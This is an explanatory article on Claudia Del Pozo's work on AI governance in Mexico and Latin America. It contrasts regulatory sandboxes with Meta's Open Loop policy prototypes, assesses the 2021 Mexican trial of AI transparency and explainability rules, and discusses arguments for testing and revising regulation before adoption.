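# Claudia Del Pozo on regulatory sandboxes and policy prototyping for AI in Latin America

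## Claudia Del Pozo's work and the two ways of testing AI rules

Claudia Del Pozo is a Mexican specialist in technology policy and the founder of the Eon Institute, a think tank that split off from the organisation C Minds in 2023. In 2021 she coordinated a trial in which ten companies in Mexico applied draft rules on AI transparency and explainability to their own systems. She later coordinated a similar trial in Uruguay. Transparency here means telling people that an AI system is in use, what it does and what data it uses. Explainability means giving people an understandable account of how the system reached an output or decision.

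Both trials were part of Open Loop, Meta's program for testing AI policies with companies, governments and other partners. Open Loop calls them policy prototypes, while some biographies of Del Pozo call them sandboxes. The terms refer to different procedures, and confusing them gives the wrong idea of what happened in Mexico.

### From C Minds to the Eon Institute

Del Pozo joined C Minds, a women-led Mexican organisation concerned with the social effects of new technology, in 2016. By 2019 she was its head of operations, the title on her slides for *Inteligencia Artificial, Modelos de Negocio y Comercio Internacional* (2019), a talk on AI and trade. C Minds started the Eon Resilience Lab during the 2020 pandemic, according to its *Strengthening Online Privacy and Security Guidelines Could Benefit Over 30 Million Children*. Del Pozo became the lab's director. A+ Alliance's directory entry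 *Claudia Del Pozo* describes the work as research and pilot projects that end in public policy recommendations.

She also managed the national AI agenda of IA2030MX, a Mexican coalition on AI policy, as the Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo* records. Mexico issued Latin America's first national AI strategy in 2018, but the effort lost momentum when government priorities shifted, according to the Pacific Council's *Beyond National Strategies* (2023), the announcement of an event at which Del Pozo spoke. The announcement also lists Meta, the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and the British Embassy as her partners in drafting recommendations on privacy in the metaverse, so her work with Meta went beyond the two trials.

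The Eon Institute opened in the summer of 2023 as an independent spin-out of the lab. Del Pozo stayed on at C Minds as a senior consultant and joined a British government advisory council on emerging technologies in Mexico. *Mexico's Artificial Intelligence Future Pt. 1* (February 2025), a podcast from the Baker Institute at Rice University in Texas, introduced her as the Eon Institute's founder and director.

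### How a regulatory sandbox works

The term "sandbox" comes from software, where programmers run untried code in an isolated environment. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) borrowed it in 2015 for a scheme that lets financial firms try new products on real customers under supervision. Brennen and Perault (2024) report in *Experimenting with experimentation* that more than 50 other countries have since set up financial sandboxes of some kind. Regulators then applied the idea in other fields. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) lists 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology as of January 2025, 31 of them national schemes aimed at AI.

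A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which a regulator lets organisations test a product or practice, sometimes with legal relief, and learns from the result. The fullest recent attempt to define the concept is Moraes's *After all, what are Regulatory Sandboxes?*, a 2026 review of more than 40 academic and policy sources that together cover over 100 sandboxes. Details vary by country and sector, but sandboxes usually run as follows.

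To enter a sandbox, a firm applies with a product or service that it presents as new. Moraes finds that few regulators have the means to measure novelty, so sandbox staff often rely on their own judgement. The FCA also wants the product to be fairly close to market. Most jurisdictions in a World Bank study required applicants to show that they could compensate customers for any harm.

The regulator and the firm agree on a test plan that sets out what the firm will test, on whom, for how long and with what safeguards. The World Bank examined 99 financial projects, 73 of which had testing periods of six months to two years. Energy and transport trials can take several years because they involve infrastructure.

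The regulator supervises the test and advises the firm on how the law applies, while the firm reports on its progress. Supervision is cooperative, but the regulator can suspend the trial if the firm ignores advice or fails to act on a known risk. In serious cases, the firm can face enforcement.

When a firm leaves the sandbox, it and the regulator usually agree on a report of what it tested and the results. In licensed sectors such as finance, a temporary authorisation may become permanent. Under the European Union's AI Act, a firm can later use its sandbox documents as evidence of compliance, though they do not prove that it meets every requirement.

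The regulator is supposed to use what it learns from a sandbox to inform guidance or changes in the law. Britain's data protection authority, for example, publishes reports on individual projects and broader reports on what it has learned. If a regulator publishes nothing, the firms in the sandbox get tailored legal advice that their competitors do not.

The definitions in Moraes's review differ on whether a sandbox must offer relief from legal rules. In a 2020 paper the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined a sandbox as "a limited form of regulatory waiver or flexibility", which makes relief essential. The legal scholar Anton Didenko also requires exceptions from the ordinary rules, as well as real customers. The World Bank says a sandbox "may feature" waivers. Business at OECD, which represents companies, mentions guidance from the regulator but not waivers, and Brazil's data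 protection authority writes of testing innovations against the regulatory framework but doesn't mention loosening it. Moraes lists flexibility among seven core features, but writes in the review's closing definition that sandboxes only "often" rely on it.

The looser view is more useful for AI. Much of the law that applies to AI systems is data protection law, which does not work through licences, so a regulator has no licence requirements to relax. Norway's data protection authority ran a sandbox for AI projects from 2021 to 2025 and used it mostly to work out what Europe's data protection rules required of each project. A definition that required waivers would exclude that scheme, which Moraes uses as a model case.

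Even when regulators grant relief, it tends to be narrow. A regulator may promise in a letter not to take enforcement action if stated conditions are met, grant a restricted licence, or suspend a few named duties during the test. The FCA can relax its own rules but not national or international law outside its remit, and it has never freed a participant from liability for harm. Australia's financial regulator tried a blanket exemption, but some academics denied that the result was a sandbox.

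### How a policy prototype works

A policy prototype is a draft rule or guideline that volunteers apply to their own products so that its drafters can correct it before anyone adopts it. The idea comes from design, where a prototype is a cheap early version that people build to learn from. Stanford Law School's *Prototyping for policy* describes it as a quicker way to see a policy's value and effects, "even before a more official 'pilot'".

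Open Loop does this regularly. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank that has worked with the program, describes it as "initiated and led by Meta" in *Experimental governance meets emerging tech*. In the first European trial, ten AI companies worked with a draft law requiring risk assessments, and Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* called the results "very promising". Later trials tested the EU's proposed AI Act, with more than 50 companies, and risk-management guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Meta develops AI itself, so it has a direct interest in the content of such rules.

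According to Open Loop's *How we work*, the organisers first identify what the regulator wants to achieve and which requirements look unclear, costly or technically unworkable. They then gather partners, ideally policymakers, academics and civil society groups as well as companies.

The partners write the draft rule together. The draft comes with a playbook, a guide that shows companies how to comply, with examples and further resources. A separate test framework sets out how the organisers will judge whether the draft meets its goals.

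Companies that would be subject to such a rule then apply the draft and the playbook to their real products. They report whether they understood the text, whether it achieves its purpose, what compliance would cost, whom it affects and what side effects it might have. The organisers collect the answers in a report with recommendations, and the drafters can then revise the text. Open Loop's role ends there, and if an official body wrote the original text, that body has no duty to change it.

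### One credit-scoring model, two procedures

The following example is invented, including its numbers. A lender has a model that uses phone bill payment records to score loan applicants who have no credit history. An existing rule requires a loan officer to review every refusal, and the lender thinks this makes small loans too expensive.

In a sandbox, the lender applies to the financial regulator. The regulator admits it and lifts the review rule for 12 months, for at most 2,000 applicants and only for small loans. The lender grants or refuses loans to real people during the test, and every month it reports refusals, defaults and complaints. In the fifth month the regulator notices that the model refuses many people who share a phone contract with a relative, and it requires the lender to restore human review for those cases. At the end the two agree on an exit report. The lender then knows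 whether it may continue using the model, and the regulator has some evidence on whether its review rule is worth keeping.

In a policy prototype, the review rule stays unchanged. The organisers give the lender a draft that reads: "A lender must tell each refused applicant the main reasons for the refusal." The playbook includes sample letters. The lender's staff struggle to write such letters for their model, because it uses 140 inputs and the draft does not specify how many reasons count as "main". They spend 60 hours on this, and half of a small group of test readers misunderstand the result. The lender reports these problems, and the drafters change the text to "up to four reasons, in words the applicant can check". Applicants gain no right to a letter, and the lender may abandon the exercise the next day.

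### What the two names suggest about the Mexican trial

A sandbox usually tests a product under existing law, with a regulator in charge, while a prototype tests the rule itself without binding anyone. Brennen and Perault make much the same distinction when they call a sandbox "the inverse of a policy experiment", but their policy experiments also include field trials with real effects, such as a Los Angeles scheme that paid 3,200 residents $1,000 a month for a year. They would combine the two in a government-run trial that tests new products and new rules together.

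The distinction between sandboxes and policy prototyping is not always clear. Open Loop also tests existing rules, and Spain's government ran a pilot sandbox in which companies practiced meeting AI Act requirements before they fully applied. The Datasphere Initiative holds that sandboxes can come before a regulation, during its drafting or after it, and finds no consensus on how to classify them. Trials can be told apart more reliably by who ran them and whether taking part changed a company's position with the regulator.

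The two procedures also have different weaknesses. In a sandbox, relaxed rules may expose customers to harm, and customers may mistake a firm's admission for an official seal of quality. Brennen and Perault cite critics who call this "riskwashing". A prototype puts far fewer people at risk, but that also limits what the organisers can learn from it. Companies that volunteer may be keener or better prepared than others, and none of them faces a penalty. They can tell the drafters directly what they think a rule costs, while the people the AI system is used on have a say only if the organisers include them.

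The Inter-American Dialogue's *Claudia del Pozo* and the Wilson Center's biography both say that she coordinated a "sandbox" for more transparent and explainable AI in Mexico. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* calls the same trial a "Public Policy Prototype". Earlier, the Pacific Council wrote of "policy prototypes" in January 2023, and WIRED en Español (2023) used the same term in Spanish in a speaker's biography that September. Organisations often adapt the biographies that speakers send them, so Del Pozo may not have made the change to "sandbox" herself.

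The Mexican trial could just about qualify as a sandbox under the proposed definition, which puts "coordinating entities" in charge where one might expect regulators. Moraes also mentions sandboxes led by civil society organisations. But Moraes argues that the regulator's leading role separates a regulatory sandbox from other kinds of testing, and most readers will understand the word that way.

Calling the Mexican trial a "sandbox" makes it sound as if INAI, Mexico's national institute for transparency and data protection at the time, was in charge. INAI supported the trial, but Meta, C Minds and the IDB developed the rules and the playbook. The term also suggests that the ten companies received legal relief, or that an authority had checked and approved their products, when they were testing a draft of the rules. And it could lead someone to count Mexico among the countries with an official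 AI sandbox because of a trial that a company's program organised.

The term "public policy prototype" also has a weakness, because "public" may suggest a bill that a ministry was preparing. The text the ten companies worked with had no legal force, and no authority had committed to adopting it.

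## The Open Loop trial of transparency and explainability rules in Mexico

The Mexican trial ran from February to August 2021. Ten Mexican companies that used AI tested a draft policy, which the organisers called a governance framework, and its playbook. The draft covered AI systems in general, including automated decision-making systems, which make or largely determine decisions about people. Open Loop published the report in August 2023.

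### Who ran the trial

Meta, then called Facebook, supplied the Open Loop program. C Minds took part through Del Pozo's Eon Resilience Lab, and the IDB through fAIr LAC, its initiative on responsible AI. Del Pozo had already co-written the report that launched an IDB observatory on AI for social good. fAIr LAC also lists the IDB Group and C Minds among the leaders of a project in the Mexican state of Jalisco, along with the state government and a university.

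Open Loop credits the partnership, including INAI's support, with keeping the trial in line with national standards and priorities on transparency and data protection. In Open Loop's general method, regulators "vet outcomes" and give strategic guidance, but its summary of the Mexican trial does not specify whether INAI did either.

Del Pozo wrote about the trial while it was under way, in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). She expected it to offer lessons on the feasibility of such projects and on AI ethics in practice, and to bring out the views of Mexican companies, government and others. She called it "the world's very first public policy prototype for transparent and explainable AI" and the third policy prototype on AI governance anywhere.

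The second claim fits Open Loop's dates, since the program had begun trials in Singapore and Europe in 2020. The first is doubtful, because the Singapore trial dealt with the same subject and started ten months before the Mexican one. Del Pozo may have meant that the Singapore trial tested guidance for companies while the Mexican one tested a public policy, but she does not draw that distinction in the essay.

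### What the organisers recommended

Open Loop's summary sets out the recommendations the organisers made after the test but does not reproduce the clauses the companies applied, so the recommendations should not be read as the text of the prototype.

The organisers want companies to explain their AI systems concisely and in terms that people can easily understand, including the reasons for decisions and details of how the system processes data. Companies should build these explanations into the user's journey, the sequence of screens and steps through which a person uses the product, with notifications, messages and visual aids. The organisers also want users and other stakeholders to understand the system's internal workings, and they want the benefits of transparency and explainability to outweigh the cost and effort of providing them.

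A global explanation describes a system's internal workings and how it treats everyone, whereas a local explanation gives the reasons for a decision in one person's case. Someone who has just been refused a loan mostly needs a local explanation, while a regulator or a journalist looking for discrimination needs a global one. It is difficult to offer both concisely.

The lender in the earlier invented example would follow the recommendation on the user's journey by putting a notice on the application screen, telling applicants before they submit anything that software will score them on their phone bills. It would give the reasons for a refusal in the refusal message. A link could lead to details of where the phone records come from and how the lender uses them. None of this would appear only in the terms and conditions, where few people would find it.

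The reasons are the difficult part, even for a very simple model. Suppose the lender's model adds 1.5 points for every month that an applicant has held a phone contract and subtracts 10 points for every late payment. An applicant with an eight-month contract and three late payments falls short. To name the main reason, the lender has to compare this applicant with someone else:

- The average approved applicant has a 36-month contract and no late payments. Against that person, the short contract costs the applicant 42 points and the late payments cost 30, so the main reason is the short contract.
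- An applicant who only just passed has a 12-month contract and one late payment. Against that person, the short contract costs 6 points and the late payments cost 20, so the main reason is late payment.

Both letters would be accurate, but one tells the applicant to wait and the other to pay on time. A rule that requires only "the reasons for the decision" would permit either. A policy prototype can expose this kind of gap if the organisers read the letters themselves and compare those of different companies.

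A real Mexican lender would also have to comply with existing financial regulation. According to *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this regulation already applies indirectly to AI credit scoring through requirements on risk management and transparency. A useful playbook would therefore have to show which messages satisfy both sets of rules.

### What the trial measured

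Open Loop's summary of the Mexican trial groups its conclusions under clarity and effectiveness, viability, comprehensive explanations and integration with the user experience.

The only figure the summary gives on any of this is the number of companies. It omits how many of them understood the draft, how many hours they spent on it and what a compliant message cost. These omissions matter most for viability. The advice that benefits should outweigh costs could mean that the companies found the draft expensive, or it could be a general caution the organisers would have given anyway. Without costs for at least a few types of system, a legislator could not use the advice to choose between a strict rule and a mild one.

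When Facebook introduced Open Loop, it also promised that participants would use the lessons from each trial to improve the draft. The summary of the Mexican trial presents recommendations but doesn't mention a revised draft.

### The same subject in Singapore

Open Loop's Singapore trial is a useful comparison because it covered the same subject with a similar number of companies. The details below come from Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping* and its page on Mexico.

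| | Singapore | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | April 2020 to March 2021 | February to August 2021 |
| Companies | 12, from across the Asia-Pacific region | 10, from Mexico |
| Starting point | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and its self-assessment guide | A new framework that the partners developed |
| Public authorities | Two government bodies, as partners | INAI, in a supporting role |
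| Report | July 2022 | August 2023 |

The two bodies in Singapore were the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission. Open Loop followed the companies as they received the prototype, worked with it and built explanations into their products. It assessed whether the text was clear, effective and "actionable", meaning that a company could put it into practice.

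The most important difference is that Singapore already had official guidance, and the bodies behind it were partners in the trial. If a company found a passage confusing, those bodies could correct it. Mexico had no equivalent text, so the partners there could write more freely, but it was unclear where their recommendations would be used after the trial.

The Singapore recommendations also include more measures to help companies. These include developing best practices for judging what explainability adds for a company and estimating what it costs to implement, providing toolkits, certifications and training, and better tailoring guidance to each company's context. The Mexican recommendations focus more on the messages that users see.

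### What ten companies can show

A trial with ten companies is a reasonable way to catch common drafting errors, though it will miss many problems that are specific to one industry. If a clause would confuse one company in five, the chance that it confuses at least one of ten randomly chosen companies is about 89%. For a problem that affects one company in twenty, the chance falls to 40%.

A trial with ten companies is a poor way to measure how common a problem is. If seven of ten randomly chosen companies found a draft clear, the share of all companies that would find it clear could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The ten companies in this trial were also volunteers, not a random sample. A small firm that buys its AI from a supplier and cannot see how it works might be unable to follow a draft that these companies could.

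The costs that companies report may also be too high or too low. A company that expects regulation has a reason to report high costs. But a trial leaves out some expenses of a real rule, such as keeping records for an inspector or defending a complaint, and the playbook gives participants help they might otherwise have to buy. The Singapore recommendation on estimating costs suggests that companies there lacked an agreed method. Unless the Mexican organisers devised one, their ten companies may have counted different things.

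Information about benefits is even harder to collect from companies, because many of the benefits go to other people. A loan applicant who learns that they were refused because of someone else's late payments can dispute the decision. The lender would record the staff time spent on the dispute as a cost and might record no benefit. A viability test that relies on the lender's answers would therefore be biased against requiring explanations.

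### The people on the receiving end

Open Loop's summary names the ten companies as the testers and does not mention any test with loan applicants, patients, job seekers or other people about whom the systems made decisions. Under Open Loop's method, consumer associations and civil rights groups are supposed to represent the perspective of users and citizens, but the summary lists no such group among the Mexican partners. C Minds is outside government and industry and could have spoken for users, but it also helped to write the draft. In her essay, Del Pozo promised the perspective of "other stakeholders" without identifying them.

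This omission would affect the central question of the trial, because a company can report whether it understood the rule but cannot reliably report whether its customers understood the explanation. Much of what the organisers recommend depends on customers understanding it. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) gives good reason to doubt companies' judgement, since developers in its large-scale experiment struggled to design explanations that were meaningful to end users. A better test would be to show the messages to people who had received a decision and ask them what information the system had used and what they could do next.

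Groups representing affected people may also want things that on-screen messages cannot provide. *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), by the Mexican digital rights organisation R3D, covers explainability from a system's design to its suspension and discusses the conflict between algorithmic transparency and trade secrets. A company could fully follow the advice on notifications and visual aids and still refuse to let an outsider examine the model.

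### Meta's sponsorship

Meta's services automatically rank posts, target advertisements and remove content, so the company was helping to write and test a rule that could apply to its own systems. This was a serious conflict of interest, whatever the intentions of the people involved.

The recommendations only partly favour the sponsor. Giving users the reasons for decisions would be a considerable task for a company that makes as many automated decisions as Meta, but any company could use the viability recommendation to argue for doing less. The summary does not mention audits, penalties or a right to challenge a decision, though a text on transparency need not cover these, so their absence proves little. A sponsor can still influence a trial by choosing its subject and options before anyone collects answers. One of the Singapore recommendations was to demonstrate the value of policy experimentation,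 which is Open Loop's own product.

Open Loop addresses such concerns through its mix of partners. In Mexico, it worked with a development bank and a local organisation, with support from a national regulator. Each had a reputation to protect, which is a real safeguard against a one-sided text. It is weaker than an outside review, because the partners shared responsibility for the project and an interest in its success. The lab's description of itself in Del Pozo's 2021 biography includes working with "Big Tech". The findings would have been much easier to trust if someone with no part in the drafting had evaluated the trial and the companies' anonymised answers had been published.

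### Two years to a report

By Open Loop's dates, the report on the Mexican trial appeared 24 months after the trial ended, an unusually long gap for the program. The gap was about two months for its first European trial, four months for the one on the EU's proposed AI Act, about a year for Brazil and 16 months for Singapore. The summary does not include a reason for the delay. The page for the podcast episode *AI ethics and governance for Latin America* describes Del Pozo as "currently directing" the prototype and mentions an award from 2022, so work may have continued after the companies finished, unless the biography was out of date.

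A slow report is a particular problem for a method meant to give lawmakers quick evidence. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the trial ended in August 2021 but before the report was published, so the trial could not have tested products built on it. The advice on telling people about automated decisions still applies to a credit score or a shortlist of job applicants, but it is less clear how a company should give reasons for a general-purpose chatbot's answer.

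### INAI's abolition and later Mexican rules

INAI, the only Mexican authority named in the trial, no longer exists. The decree that abolished this autonomous constitutional body took effect on 21 March 2025 (Alpizar Vázquez 2025, *Datos abiertos en México*). Its work on access to information passed to several federal and state authorities with differing capacities. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Nuevas leyes en materia de transparencia y protección de datos personales*, says the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Governance took over INAI's functions. CMS lists the same ministry among several bodies that oversee parts of AI, since Mexico has no single AI regulator.

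Alpizar Vázquez found that the change interrupted collaborative projects, including a national open data policy. That policy was unrelated to Open Loop, but its interruption illustrates the risk for any project that relies on a regulator's goodwill. The same decree issued a new law on personal data held by private parties, which would have been a natural place to require explanations of automated decisions.

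Open Loop's summary does not claim that the trial influenced this law or any other Mexican rule. Interest in the subject has continued. *Mexico Unveils National Declaration on Ethical AI to Guide Public Policy* (Werner, 2026) reports that the federal science ministry and the digital agency presented a declaration of principles for the ethical use and development of AI in February 2026. In June 2026, slides from gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026), an international evaluation event, still listed algorithmic transparency and explainability among Mexico's challenges.

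Mexico does have a binding rule for people who work through digital platforms. As OBSERVACOM describes it, Article 291-J of the platform-work legislation requires companies to disclose the rules by which algorithms assign tasks. They must also produce a document that explains what happens when a worker fulfils or fails to fulfil an order, how customer ratings affect the worker, and which incentives and penalties apply. The document forms part of the worker's contract, and a federal labour authority must authorise and register it. These duties are much more specific than the trial's published recommendations.

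## Del Pozo's case for regulation built on evidence and revision

Del Pozo has run trials of AI rules, but most of her public statements are about why Mexico needs AI rules and a strategy at all. Her most direct statement on policy prototypes is still her 2021 essay on the Mexican trial, which gives reasons for running that one trial. The general argument for testing rules before adopting them comes mainly from Open Loop and other advocates, though parts of it fit her views.

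### What Del Pozo wants for Mexico

Del Pozo made her clearest statement on regulation in October 2024, shortly after Microsoft announced a $1.3 billion investment in cloud computing and AI in Mexico. The Inter-American Dialogue asked several experts about the investment for *What Is the Future of Mexico's Tech Investments?*, and she replied jointly with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University. They argued that the social benefit would depend largely on the new government's AI policies. They wrote that Mexico needed governance tools, "the first being a regulation of the use of AI". They said such regulation would promote the legitimacy and transparency of AI applications, and accountability when something went wrong.

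They did not say whether this should be a statute, who would enforce it or whether anyone should test it first. Another contributor, Efrén Mezura-Montes of the University of Veracruz, did ask for tests, but of AI tools, which he said should pass evaluations that rule out harm. Del Pozo and Baeza-Yates also raised concerns about the construction of a data centre in Querétaro, where water is scarce. No trial of transparency rules could address that problem.

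The same reply criticized Mexico for lacking a national AI strategy, so the authors evidently no longer counted the one from 2018. Del Pozo had emphasized this point more a little earlier, in the Wilson Center's *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The center lists that article on her page and on that of Daniela Rojas Arroyo, a project manager at the Eon Institute. The article followed a conference on AI in farming, health care and finance that Del Pozo opened on 29 August 2024, according to the Wilson Center's *AI Governance in Latin America* (2024).

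Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo wrote that Mexico had invested in talent and digital infrastructure, but that other countries were overtaking it because it lacked a national vision. They cited Mexico's fall from 22nd place in 2018 to 68th in 2023 in an index of governments' readiness for AI. They also reported that even health institutions keen on AI hesitated to go ahead without clear guidance on regulation.

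The health example is the best evidence in the article that missing rules can slow adoption. It does not extend to farming, where the obstacles they listed were poor infrastructure, too little training and government support, and a lack of information about what farmers need. The index is weaker evidence because it measures governments rather than companies or hospitals. A country's rank can also fall when an index adds countries or changes its method.

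Del Pozo's other recommendations are about who takes part in the AI economy. The slides for her 2019 talk end with a call for an ethics agenda and a policy on the digital transformation of small and medium-sized firms. In November 2023, she spoke at a Senate round table on gender, inclusion and social responsibility. According to the news site Vocero, she urged senators to promote bills to include more women in science and technology, so that a more diverse group would develop new technologies and teach others about them. She did not propose trials on either occasion.

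### Why test a rule before adopting it

The argument for testing rules first combines four claims, which need separate support.

One argument for regulation built on evidence and revision is that AI changes faster than legislatures can rewrite statutes. IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, recommends sandboxes and prototypes for Latin America partly because AI is "dynamic and rapidly evolving". The Eon Institute's stated mission is to prepare society for rapid technological change, but Del Pozo does not argue in her articles on Mexico that AI outpaces statutes. Colombia's Universidad de los Andes reported in 2026 that more than 80% of the AI rules proposed in the region had entered the legislative process since the start of 2023.

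The speed of change in AI is a better argument for revising rules than for testing them. A trial reveals a draft's current faults, but the corrected rule becomes outdated as quickly as any other unless someone reviews it. Some duties, though, become outdated slowly. For example, a lender can be required to tell a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision whether it uses a simple formula or a neural network, although the reasons are harder to find with a neural network.

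Advocates also claim that legislators lack evidence on what a rule would cost and whether companies could follow it. This is the core of Meta's case for its Open Loop program, whose stated aim is rules that are "understandable, effective and feasible in practice". Del Pozo comes close to this view in her entry in the A+ Alliance directory, which presents research and pilot projects as the route to policy recommendations. The Eon Institute likewise studied AI trends and risks in Mexico's 2024 vote to inform later strategies, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Generative AI and its Influence on Mexico's 2024 Elections* (2024).

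The Mexican Senate's discussions give this claim some support. José Luis Hernández, the founder of White Bx Project, complained at one round table that notaries, the tax office and the economy ministry did not understand what an AI company was, Vocero reported. Specialists at the round table also said that regulation would not stop innovation, according to Vocero. Senator Alejandra Lagunes, who organised the discussions, later warned that "regulating based on fear can halt innovation", Stabroek News reported in *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow*. Both positions are too general to test, but a trial can show whether a particular duty would make companies delay or drop a product.

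Del Pozo argues that rules copied from the EU may not fit local institutions. IAPP found that most Latin American countries were drawing on the EU's AI Act for their bills, though the Act reflects Europe's regulatory experience and institutional capacity. *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, an IDB paper, likewise favours proportionate and adaptive regulation over uniform solutions. The IDB was a partner in the Mexican trial, so it is not an independent source on this question.

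It is not clear how closely Latin American countries will copy the EU's AI Act. *Latin America unlikely to see EU-style AI regulation, practitioners say* (Andrews, 2025) reported the doubts of data protection and digital specialists. *Artificial intelligence* (Deslandes, 2026) described countries still choosing between the EU's approach, the United States' approach and neither. Del Pozo took part in a consultation on the EU's Act, according to the Wilson Center. She and Baeza-Yates argued for policies that would help Mexico create AI suited to its own needs, but this is a view about products and leaves open whether the EU's law would suit Mexico.

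Even if European rules fit badly, a trial among companies would detect only part of the problem. Ten companies can report that they do not understand a clause taken from EU law, but their reports would not show whether a Mexican regulator could inspect their systems or whether a court could settle a dispute about an explanation.

Finally, advocates expect trials to teach both regulators and companies. IAPP values them because the two can work together on an AI application before it spreads through society. According to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*, its trial in the United States let companies learn the risk-management guidance issued by NIST, the standards agency, and gave NIST evidence of what companies did in practice. Of the advocates' claims, Del Pozo comes closest to making this one herself, since her 2021 essay was largely about the lessons she expected. Companies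 and officials outside a trial learn little until the organisers publish, which took two years in the Mexican case.

### Feasible for companies, useful to the public

A rule can be easy for companies to follow and still do little for anyone else. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that lenders refuse 1,000 applicants. Under a lax draft of the rule, every applicant gets a standard notice, and 50 learn something they can act on. Under a stricter draft, the lenders manage to write specific reasons for only 600 applicants, but 300 of them learn something they can act on. The lenders would report that the lax draft was more feasible, though the stricter one helps six times as many people.

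Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues (2024), a group of Mexican AI experts, argue that the people most likely to be harmed must take part in decisions about AI. R3D treats transparency about automated decisions as a human rights obligation. On that view, a company's costs might affect how it explains a decision, but it would still owe an explanation. R3D also warns that recent reforms make it possible for Mexican authorities to use predictive systems without adequate accountability. A trial limited to companies would produce no evidence about the authorities' systems.

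Advocates can reply that a rule protects nobody if no company can follow it. They can also point out that the method isn't limited to serving companies' interests. Open Loop lists "improving users' rights" among a trial's possible goals.

Luria (2022), in *The Hidden Value of Prototyping for Policy Making in Tech and Beyond*, gives an example from outside Meta's program. In 2016 the design studio Superflux used forecasts of air quality in the United Arab Emirates to make samples of future air that politicians and energy organisations could smell. Senators could do something similar for AI by reading refusal letters and trying to work out what the applicant should do next.

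The reply works for the method in general, but it holds for a particular trial only if that trial is designed well. Organisers would need to include the people affected and decide in advance how much public benefit would justify a higher cost. A trial that collects only companies' answers can improve the wording of a rule but cannot show that the rule is worth having.

### Trials and delay

Trials can also become a way to put off binding law. A company that dislikes a bill can support a trial of it, then argue that ten volunteers are too few to prove much and ask for a larger trial. In the meantime, refused applicants would have no right to an explanation.

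The best reply is that a trial can come before a binding rule without postponing it. Open Loop tested key articles of the EU's AI Act while the Act was still a proposal. Trials can also be quick. Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)* reports that the ten companies in the first European trial had four weeks to apply the draft to their own projects. Speed is not guaranteed, however, and the Mexican report was late.

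A legislature could guard against endless testing by passing the duty first, with a fixed date for it to take effect. Organisers would have until that date to propose corrections, and a late report would not delay the law. Companies would also have more reason to take part, because they would know the duty was coming.

Some rules do not need a trial. The federal bill described in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses* would ban sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. The harm is already clear, and the people who make these deepfakes will not volunteer to test the ban. Policy prototypes suit duties that a willing company might misunderstand or find too costly, such as explaining a decision.

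Mexico still had no comprehensive AI law in July 2026, according to Legal 500 (2026). The shift in government priorities that stalled the national strategy is a more likely cause than a trial with ten companies. Del Pozo's position does not support using trials as a substitute for law, since she and Baeza-Yates put regulation first among the tools Mexico needs.

### Regulators with few staff

A regulator needs people who can design a test, understand the systems and act on the results. Open Loop concluded from its European work that AI sandboxes require clear goals, technical expertise and transparency. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) explains that Mexico's fintech law provides for a sandbox, but another Chambers guide found that the authorities had not authorised any. A shortage of staff may be one reason, though financial firms may also have seen little to gain from applying.

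Some advocates see the region's late start as an advantage. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* suggests that countries without entrenched regulation can move straight to models that reflect local constraints. But a country with few existing rules may also have few officials experienced in enforcing them.

The stronger reply is that enforcing a law takes far more staff than testing one, so a regulator that cannot manage a small trial is unlikely to manage the law either. Open Loop's method includes estimating what a rule would cost to enforce, so a legislature could learn of the shortage in time to act. Suppose an inspector needs three days to check one company's explanations. Checking ten companies would take 30 days, but checking 2,000 would take 6,000 days, or about 27 inspectors working 220 days a year each. A regulator with five inspectors could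 check fewer than 400 companies a year. The legislature could then pay for more inspectors, limit the duty to larger companies or rely on complaints from the public.

An outside organisation can also run the trial, as happened in Mexico. This saves the regulator work but gives more influence to whoever pays, which in Mexico was Meta. The regulator's staff also learn less, which matters because a lack of experienced staff was the original problem.

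### Clear rules and changing rules

Revision also has a drawback, which the hesitant health institutions in Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo's article illustrate. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system expects to use it for years, so it could remain as hesitant as it is now if the rules might change every 12 months.

In Stanford Law School's *Prototyping for policy*, Verena Kontschieder criticised the usual policy cycle, in which officials write a policy at one stage and evaluate it at another. She thought policymakers could learn from product designers, who gave up such strict sequences long ago. But she conceded that it was "debatable whether policy should be treated the same way products or services are". Companies and citizens have to obey a new version of a law, even though they could turn down a new version of a product.

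Advocates can answer this by doing most of the revision before adoption. After that, the statute could keep a stable duty, such as giving refused applicants the main reasons, while the regulator updates its guidance on how many reasons to give and how to choose them. If the updates followed a published schedule, hospitals and lenders could plan for them. This requires an official body responsible for the guidance and willing to correct it. Singapore had such a body when Open Loop ran its trial there, but Mexico did not.

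## What sandboxes and prototypes in Latin America have shown

Del Pozo's second trial had firmer official backing than the one in Mexico. From September 2022 to April 2023, ten organisations in Uruguay tested a playbook on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), techniques for using data while limiting what it reveals about individuals. Meta's Open Loop team and C Minds' Eon Resilience Lab led the trial, according to Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2024). They worked with the IDB and two Uruguayan authorities, the e-government agency AGESIC and the data protection regulator URCDP.

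A twin trial ran in Brazil during the same months. Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* page on Brazil lists nine participating organisations and a local partner, the Instituto Liberdade Digital. Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD, and the secretariat of the national AI strategy took part only as observers.

### Privacy-enhancing technologies in Uruguay and Brazil

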